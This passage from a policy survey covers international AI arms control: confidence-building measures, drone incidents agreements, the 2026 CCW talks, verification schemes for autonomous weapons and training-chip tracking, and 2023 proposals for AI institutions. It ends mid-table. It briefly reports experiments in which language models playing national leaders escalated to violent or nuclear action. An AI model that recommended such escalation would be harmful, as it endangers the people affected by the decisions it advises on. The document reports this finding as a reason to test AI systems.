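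Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Twelve newer models behaved similarly in a 2025 study. Much better models have since replaced all of these, and a simulated crisis leaves out the advisers and procedures around a real leader. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what today's systems would recommend, but they are a good reason to test those systems before relying on their advice.

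### Measures that leave weapons alone

Limits on weapons are difficult partly because each side has to give something up. A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that makes misunderstandings less likely without limiting anyone's forces. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They could still hold the manoeuvres, but their neighbours were less likely to mistake them for an invasion.

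Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020. They worried about three kinds of risk. AI might change warfare in general, for instance by speeding up decisions. Machine-learning systems might fail in unexpected ways and start a conflict that nobody wanted. Some uses, above all in nuclear operations, might be too dangerous even if failures were rare. They thought that all countries shared an interest in avoiding accidental war and could start by sharing information and giving notice about their AI systems. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the three researchers saw the early stage of government investment in AI as a reason to begin talking then.

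Horowitz and Scharre compiled a longer list of confidence-building measures in 2021 for the Center for a New American Security. Some only involve talking, such as meetings between academics or military officers from rival countries. A government could also explain publicly how it tests military AI, or work with others on common testing standards, so that its rivals would worry less about it fielding unreliable systems. Other measures are for states to mark their autonomous vehicles, keep them out of sensitive areas, promise human control over nuclear launches and agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The last two would restrict forces slightly, so they come close to traditional arms control.

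Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania of Georgetown University suggested an "Open Skies on AI" agreement in 2019. The name comes from the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. The photographs were useful because a tank division is hard to hide from the air. AI offers nothing comparable to photograph, so a state would mostly learn what its rival chose to show. Showing more would involve the same trade-off between transparency and security as in 1946. The original treaty has also lost its two most important members, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

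Openness about testing avoids some of this difficulty. A navy can describe how it checks that its drones obey a recall order without revealing how they find submarines. However, the description only helps if rivals believe it, and a government could mislead them by publishing a rigorous testing manual and not following it.

### When two drones meet at sea

The most concrete item on Horowitz and Scharre's list is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. They based it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s, the two navies had followed and harassed each other's ships, sometimes causing collisions. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

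The 1972 agreement required captains to keep far enough away to avoid collisions, and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over those ships. The navies also agreed on signals, gave warning of dangerous exercises, and met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. Serious incidents became less common, but the agreement worked better against recklessness than against deliberate policy. In 1988, two Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two American warships that had entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union in the Black Sea.

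Suppose one country's uncrewed patrol boat is guarding a naval exercise when another country's uncrewed surveillance boat approaches. The patrol boat's software treats anything within 500 metres as a possible attacker, so the boat turns away and switches on its targeting radar. The surveillance boat's software tries to stay within 400 metres of whatever it is watching, so the boat follows. It also treats targeting radar as a sign that someone is about to fire. Both programs are working as their designers intended, but together they could turn a routine encounter into a shooting incident before anyone on shore noticed.

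An incidents agreement might require both drones to stay 1,000 metres apart, keep their targeting radars off and broadcast a standard warning before using force. The surveillance drone would then stop well short of the patrol boat. If a fault kept it moving, the patrol boat would send the warning, withdraw and alert an officer. The two navies could compare their records afterwards, as they did under the 1972 agreement.

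These rules would be easier to check than most rules about AI, because each side could see how the other's drones behaved. Scharre and Lamberth recommend the same approach for autonomous ships, for the same reason. They also warn that a country could change its drones' behaviour overnight with a software update. Its rivals would probably notice at the next encounter, but that could be too late if they met during a crisis.

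Good rules would not prevent every mistake. If 1,000 drones each had one close encounter a day and misread one in 100,000, they would still make three or four dangerous mistakes a year. Navies would therefore need a quick way to tell each other that an attack had been an error. An opponent could also exploit the rules. If a drone always had to give way, a few fishing boats could chase it out of its patrol area.

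The precedent is also limited because the two navies in 1972 wanted to protect their own crews. Nobody dies when two uncrewed boats collide, so governments have less reason to be careful, but also less reason to retaliate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off an air strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An incidents agreement would matter most when an autonomous weapon met a crewed ship or aircraft.

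### A binding ban or modest steps

Supporters of a ban and supporters of confidence-building often have different dangers in mind. An incidents agreement would help prevent accidental war between powerful states, but it would not protect a civilian whom an autonomous drone mistook for a soldier. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The ICRC's legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, also objects on moral grounds to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions at all, and told NPR that better technology cannot fix this problem.

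A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover most of the drones that already cause suffering, because people still control them, even if remotely. NPR reports UN figures showing that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but these deaths are weaker evidence for such a ban than they may seem. The stronger argument is that states find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, and small drones show how quickly armies can come to depend on a new weapon.

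Scharre and Lamberth's history supports both sides of the argument. Complete bans have worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which supports the campaigners. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties contain a simple prohibition and put the exceptions into the definitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, though detailed definitions would be risky for a technology that is still changing. On the other hand, their finding that an agreement's legal status hardly matters suggests that a voluntary agreement the major powers followed would achieve more than a treaty they refused to sign.

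Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth used, argued that a ban could hardly count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stayed out. The landmine treaty is a partial counterexample. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made mines disreputable and most countries destroyed their stocks. But even a successful ban can weaken when states feel less safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they might need mines for their own defence and left the treaty.

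Fujimoto and Benz think that countries are still working out what they want from military AI, so it may be too early for arms control. They see confidence-building measures as useful in the meantime. The danger is that governments will use modest steps as a substitute for limits. A government that has signed a declaration and attended a summit can tell its critics that it is already acting responsibly. Modest steps are worth taking if they lead to more demanding ones, as Scharre and Lamberth hope, or if they prevent accidents by themselves. The declarations that states have made since 2022 show little sign of leading to more demanding steps.

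### What states had agreed to by late 2026

States have made the most progress on limiting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" these decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysis that leaders receive. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This brought in China, but it covered only the decision itself and included no means of checking compliance.

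For other military AI, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but neither China nor Russia has. Endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also repeated the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left it out.

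Broader declarations have lost support. At a summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

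None of these declarations sets rules for encounters between drones, and no International Autonomous Incidents Agreement exists. Older forms of arms control have weakened too. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. If successful agreements make later ones easier to negotiate, as Scharre and Lamberth found, losing old agreements may hinder new ones.

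The CCW members met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of legally binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) cites European diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted them.

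On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries carried on informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. France suggested a document with some binding and some non-binding parts. In the final hours, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of binding rules softened their position for fear of ending up with nothing.

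The negotiators announced a compromise under which a group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years and report in 2028. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The text does not specify whether the instrument will be binding.

The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The result goes a little beyond the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But it gives every country another chance to block an outcome in 2028, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

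Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to start a new process outside the CCW. The roughly 100 countries that want binding rules could then write a treaty without Russia's consent, as the landmine campaigners did after leaving the same forum. The treaty would not bind the largest producers of autonomous weapons unless they joined, but it could still discourage other countries from buying these weapons and give companies and banks a reason not to make or finance them.

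## Verifying that states keep an AI agreement

If the talks in Geneva produce binding limits on autonomous weapons, every army will want to know whether its rivals are keeping them. Software makes this hard to check. A country could show inspectors a drone that fires only when a soldier tells it to, then install a different program after they leave. It could also keep copies of the banned program on a disk in any office. Limits on the most capable AI systems are also hard to check, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and a permitted one the next, while the data centre looks the same from outside.

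No system of checks will catch every breach, so states have to decide how much they need to detect. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defence, who considered verification effective if a country could detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the cheater the benefit. This standard allows small breaches to go undetected, but it is hard to meet for AI. Once a developer has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the model to other places, and an inspector who finds out a month later cannot undo that.

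### Why no level of inspection may suit both sides

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rival states so rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't account for why states seldom remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

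Coe and Vaynman's explanation is the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but reveal so little that the second gains more by keeping the deal than by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms.

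These requirements can clash, as in this invented example. Suppose the inspected state would gain 6 from successful cheating and lose 4 if caught. It then gains on average by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting state, so that state would break the deal for any gain above 5.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Inspecting state's gain from exploiting secrets, if the sites hold few | The same gain, if the sites hold many |
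|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared factories | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Visits to factories and bases | 70% | 3 | 6 |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 95% | 6 | 9 |

If factories and bases hold few secrets, both states can accept visits to them. If the sites hold many, visits to both are too dangerous for the inspected state, and visits to factories alone catch too little cheating to satisfy the other state. The states then make no deal, although both would be better off with one.

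In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing. However, the model assumes that the limit itself has no drawbacks, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that it leaves out deals that restrict useful civilian activity. A limit on AI training would be such a deal, because states would give up some medical and economic benefits, so even perfect and harmless inspections might not be enough to make an agreement possible.

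They tested the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily count ships that took years to build in open yards. The powers never agreed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so a limit would have needed inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to see how poorly prepared its forces were.

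Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

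The talks on intermediate-range missiles ended better, with a treaty signed in 1987. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round of talks it devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Better equipment contributed to the treaty, as did the Soviet leadership's conclusion that its generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic political change can make arms control possible.

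The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off does not explain all of that spending, because most of these races had other causes too, such as Stalin's determination to have a bomb. The cases are more useful as comparisons for AI. A data centre resembles an aircraft factory of the 1930s more than a shipyard, because its civilian and military work look alike. The missile sensor suggests that a well-designed check can sometimes make such a site safe to inspect.

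### Sealed records of human control

The first detailed scheme for checking military AI came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) conceded that inspectors could rarely prove that a weapon had no autonomous mode, so they proposed checking that a person had ordered each attack.

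The operator's console would contain a "glass box", so called because its design would be public. When the operator chose a target and ordered an attack, the console would save what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record, and the glass box would store only the time and a "hash", a short code computed from the record. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, so the state could not edit the record later without leaving a mismatch. The hashes would look like random characters, so inspectors could collect them periodically without learning the state's tactics. A second glass box on the drone would note when the drone fired.

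Suppose a drone kills several people at a checkpoint at 14:03:20, and their government alleges that no human was involved. Investigators could ask the drone's owner for its record. If the record's hash matched the one they held, and its time stamp showed an order at 14:03:12, that would support the owner. A missing record, or an order that came after the shot, would count against the owner.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) answered diplomats who thought a ban could not be verified, arguing that the demand for meaningful human control had already solved the problem because human control leaves evidence. It does, but the evidence has gaps. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but the operator may still not have understood the target, or may have only approved the software's choice. An unregistered drone would leave no record.

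The scheme also works only after an attack. It may still deter a state from using a few illegal drones, but it would come too late for a country that had lost much of its air force to a secret swarm. Gubrud and Altmann thought a state would struggle to hide the testing such a swarm would need, and that weapons of strategic importance might require stronger measures.

### Inspecting part of the machine

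Many AI companies had published ethical principles by 2020, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. That April, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors recommended ten ways to make developers' claims about their conduct checkable, including outside audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, and shared reports of accidents. They also called for secure hardware for AI and asked laboratories to measure in detail how much computing power a project used. Most of these steps need the developer's cooperation, so they would do more to help an honest company support its claims than to expose a government determined to cheat.

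Mittelsteadt's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology returned to weapons. Mittelsteadt suggested that an army could open only a "verification zone" around a drone's weapons controls and keep most of the drone closed. A drone consists of many subsystems, and inspectors who only want to know who can order it to fire don't need to see how it manages its fuel. Earlier writers had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's code, which no army would allow.

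Simple software would guard the zone's entrance. It might let the navigation system send in a target's coordinates but block any order to fire that did not come from the human operator. Inspectors would examine this software and trace the source of the commands it receives. If an order to fire could come from a closed part of the drone, they would have to assume that AI might send it.

The report describes five mechanisms. Two are for the inspection itself, and the others are meant to reveal changes made afterwards.

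| Mechanism | What it could detect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | A route by which AI could order the weapon to fire | Existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide, and openness could help hackers |
| Looking for AI chips | Hardware suited to running AI in the weapons controls | Ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones |
| Hashing the code | Any change to the code since the last visit | Someone might find a flaw in the hash function, though this is very unlikely |
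| Keeping a scrambled but working copy of the code | Changes, by comparing copies | The best scrambling took about a day to crack, and the copy reveals what the weapon can do |
| A sensor for the radiation that electronics emit | Unfamiliar patterns that suggest new code | Worn circuits, power lines and radar jammers also change the patterns |

Some of these ideas had experimental support. Researchers funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had used emissions to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. But they had not tested the method against code that a government had spent years designing to give off the expected pattern.

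Routine updates would cause more trouble than the table suggests. Armies change their software often, and even a harmless correction would produce a new hash. Inspectors would have to return after each update or accept changes they had not examined. A hash also shows only that a file is unchanged, so a state could leave the approved file in place while the drone ran different software. Mittelsteadt presented the mechanisms as possibilities for engineers to investigate, and wrote that even an imperfect check could discourage a state that was unsure it could escape detection.

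### Shavit's plan for tracking chips

A small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor, but training the most capable models took thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inspectors can count these chips, and few factories make them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) used these facts to design a scheme for checking compliance with limits on training. The scheme does not cover personal computers and has three parts.

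The chips would keep records of their own work. Training gradually adjusts a model's "weights", the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. At random moments, on average every ten days, each chip would pause and save a copy of the weights in its memory, along with a hash that the chip's owner could not alter. If the owner could predict these moments, they could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

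The owner would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and regular copies of the whole model. For every saved set of weights that inspectors found, it would have to provide the transcript of the run that produced them. Repeating an entire run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would repeat a few short stretches and check whether the results roughly matched the transcript. They would do this on a small group of computers that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, and they would never see the data. Other programs could then test whether the run had broken a rule, for example by using too much computing power or training on code for cyberattacks.

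Finally, governments would track every advanced chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a shared directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering.

Random checks work because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses about 4,000 of them for a year in a forbidden run. About 95% of those 4,000 will have saved some weights in any given month, so a chip picked at random from all 100,000 has roughly a 3.8% chance of holding evidence. The chance that none of 60 randomly chosen chips holds evidence is 0.962⁶⁰, or about 10%, so inspecting 60 chips over the year would expose the run about nine times out of ten.

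Catching smaller training runs requires many more inspectors. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could find a forbidden run of roughly 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Under the same assumptions, enforcing the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty would require about 2,300. The number would rise in proportion to the number of chips and their speed. Detection is also guaranteed only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.

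Shavit acknowledged several unsolved problems. Nobody had a reliable way to detect a forged transcript, and researchers had already fooled the tests for a similar problem. Requiring owners to commit to their data before training would make forgery harder, but this does not work for a model that generates its own data by trial and error. Inspectors could not easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Companies had also already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features.

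### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether states have ever managed verification this difficult. It covers agreements to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. Together, these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them.

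Weaker verification systems did worse, including that of the IAEA, which repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites before its reforms of the 1990s. All of the programmes behind those sites were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, though Iraq's came close.

This record is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of attempts and cannot include violations that nobody found. The missed sites are the more useful lesson for AI. A secret nuclear programme usually needs years to produce a bomb, so other countries may still have time to respond if they find it late, but a secret data centre could finish training a model in months. Random checks of registered chips would not find the data centre, because its chips would not be in the directory.

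Baker concluded that checking AI chips could become about as manageable as checking nuclear sites, provided that states prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that they could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. They also told each other where their nuclear bases were, so it seems less far-fetched that states would disclose where their data centres are. However, Baker thought that governments would probably tolerate less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they did not yet consider AI as serious a threat.

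### What is ready and what is not

Later reports still focus on chips but are less hopeful about how soon the technology will work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that most of the methods it studied need years of development, but that states could make up for much of this by granting more access, for instance by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and a way to evade each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. The table draws mainly on these three reports.

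| Method | Readiness | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, and records of energy use, trade and payments | Usable now, even without the other state's consent | Underground sites, home-made chips, shell companies |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Usable with little preparation | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Usable once a state lets them in | Undeclared chips |
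| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Hidden cables, or training that needs less communication |
| Chips that report their location | Needs chips that resist tampering | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Devices that monitor network traffic or power use | Needs development, but some could be added to existing data centres | Work disguised as something permitted |
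| Chips that log their own work, as in Shavit's scheme | Needs development, and perhaps replacement of insecure chips | Tampering, or a supplier who builds in a weakness |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs computers that both sides trust | Forged transcripts |

The usable methods are better at finding chips than at showing what they are used for. They could support an agreement that limited how many chips a country had or where it kept them. An agreement that allowed large data centres but restricted what developers trained in them would depend much more on the unfinished methods, or on staff willing to disclose what was being trained.

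Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and it has exposed serious wrongdoing in finance. In 2016, Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million in a settlement for misusing customers' money, and the three whistleblowers later received $83 million in awards. But someone who reports a secret government project may face prison. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that a government cannot simply stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that, even then, nobody knows how well this would work if loyal employees lied.

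Developers can also spread a training run across many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that a forbidden model might be trained across sites with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors should track the chips instead of looking only for large buildings. They suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but training a model across groups would be inefficient because they would have to exchange much more. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

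In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training out with little loss of efficiency and that better algorithms would quickly get more from each chip. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This would require installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked. They rated verification for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after those five years.

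Gubrud, Altmann and Mittelsteadt concentrated on weapons, which now look like the hardest case to verify. Weapons move around, many can use ordinary processors, and armies guard their designs closely. For data centres, Shavit's general approach has survived, but his hope that secure chips could handle most of the verification has not yet been fulfilled. Baker and colleagues think that, until researchers make substantial progress, a capable state could probably get around both the chips' own records and the external devices.

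### How better monitoring can make a deal harder

Coe and Vaynman hoped that better sensors would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Satellites eased it in the Cold War by letting the superpowers count each other's missile silos without sending inspectors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that AI could worsen the trade-off, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find secrets there.

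A single report that a data centre has kept to a limit may reveal little, but a year of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, the reports might show how fast a country could expand its computing in a crisis. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyse data handed over today.

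In the invented example above, visits to factories with many secrets caught only 50% of cheats, and the inspecting state could gain 4 from what it learned. If better analysis raised the chance of detection to 65%, those visits would satisfy the inspecting state. But if the same analysis also raised the gain from 4 to 6, the inspected state would refuse the visits, and there would still be no deal despite the better monitoring.

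Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. As Daley explains their argument, missile silos are easy to recognise and distinct from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre falls between the two, because it is large enough to find but may hold commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes in one building.

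Daley thinks this problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Technical experts cannot end the dispute alone, because politicians have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor.

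The loop Daley predicts is not inevitable, as the 1987 missile treaty shows. The factory sensor worked because it collected the answer to one narrow question and nothing else of value. Daley wants the same quality in AI monitoring and calls it "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check exactly what a device collects, keeps and passes on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government. The method also would not limit what that government learned from its own spies and satellites.

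Filterability also would not give a leading country a reason to sign. Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, with no limit on how capable the models could be. Both might want this warning if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would prefer to give its rival no warning, however little the monitoring revealed.

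Daley recommends that specialists begin testing verification methods before governments settle their negotiating positions. Seismologists and other scientists did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades on ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that each country, or an unofficial group, could start by itself. The tests would measure what information a method leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Speed matters because a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model would fail Nitze's standard.

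## What the 2023 proposals took from earlier work

Shavit published his scheme for tracking chips in March 2023. Over the rest of that year, researchers, company leaders and campaigners proposed new international AI institutions faster than ever before. Many of their ideas resembled ones that a few scholars had published years earlier. But the resemblance is weak evidence that they borrowed them, because anyone looking for a precedent for inspecting a dangerous technology will probably think of the IAEA.

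### Five proposals from one year

In April, Marcus and Reuel, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, called for a neutral, non-profit agency that would convene experts and develop tools for making AI safe. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they cited the IAEA, which has inspectors, and the milder International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which advises states. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned of a government monitoring people's use of AI and punishing unapproved uses. That worry is more serious for an agency with inspectors than for one that gives advice.

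On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes their proposal for an authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers could deploy a system. The authority would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

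In July, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors proposed four institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Among them, a Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models.

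The fourth institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership between governments and companies. It would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that lacked it, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. It might offer its technology only to countries that accepted safety rules. It could also use its own systems to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers did. Ho and colleagues recognised that a system powerful enough to do this would be very dangerous if someone copied it. They also doubted that access alone would help poor countries much, since these countries would also need training and infrastructure.

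*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. That autumn, Andrea Miotti proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility. According to *International AI Institutions*, MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after showing they were safe, and a global moratorium would stop anyone else from building systems above a set computing threshold.

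### How certifying countries would work

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, each country's own regulator would license AI models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations. It would also license the companies that trained them and any data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. The international organisation would check whether each country's laws met a common standard and whether its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

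Suppose a company in an uncertified country trains a model, and a manufacturer elsewhere builds the model into its phones. Certified countries would refuse to import the phones, so the manufacturer would have a reason to choose another supplier, and the uncertified country would have a reason to seek certification. In a stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Nobody would then have to persuade governments to punish each offender, because their laws would already require it unless they acted together to prevent it. The weakness of this version is that a few large markets could make the arrangement collapse by leaving.

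Aviation already works in a similar way. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. But foreign planes are easy to identify, whereas a customs officer inspecting a phone cannot see which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accepted that software is harder to control than physical goods. They thought the restrictions would probably be legal under World Trade Organization rules, provided they reduced the risks and no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

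The 2023 proposals also cited the record of earlier international arrangements such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. Better aircraft and stricter national regulators must account for part of this improvement.

The plan keeps foreign inspectors out of companies' laboratories, which should make it easier for the leading states to accept. But other countries would have to trust American regulators to be strict with American companies, even when a delay might help China. An audit could more easily show that a regulator lacks laws or staff than that it is deliberately ignoring violations.

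### How many of the proposals were new

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models, according to what each institution would do. Their review describes about 55 if each institution counts separately, and the dates of the original publications divide these as follows:

| What the institution would do | Before 2023 | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | 3 | 4 |
| Build political agreement and set norms | 5 | 1 |
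| Coordinate policy and regulation | 3 | 3 |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | 8 | 10 |
| Keep stability and respond to emergencies | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out joint research | 9 | 3 |
| Share benefits and access | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 24 |

More than half of the proposals precede 2023, though the exact numbers depend on how one counts those that fit more than one row. The oldest is Wilson's 2013 treaty proposal, so the earlier proposals appeared at about three a year, compared with 24 in 2023 alone. Interest also moved from joint research towards enforcement. Maas and Villalobos found most of the proposals vague about the features an institution would need to succeed.

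These dates show that earlier ideas were available, but not that anyone used them. Better evidence comes from citations, shared authors, acknowledgements and careers.

### What Ho and colleagues cited

The paper by Ho and colleagues has 51 references. Only two of those from before 2023 propose new institutions for AI. Other older references cover precedents and existing bodies, including Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan and an article on the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. Leaving those aside, the paper cites these proposals for each institution:

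| Institution | Proposals from before 2023 | Proposals from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
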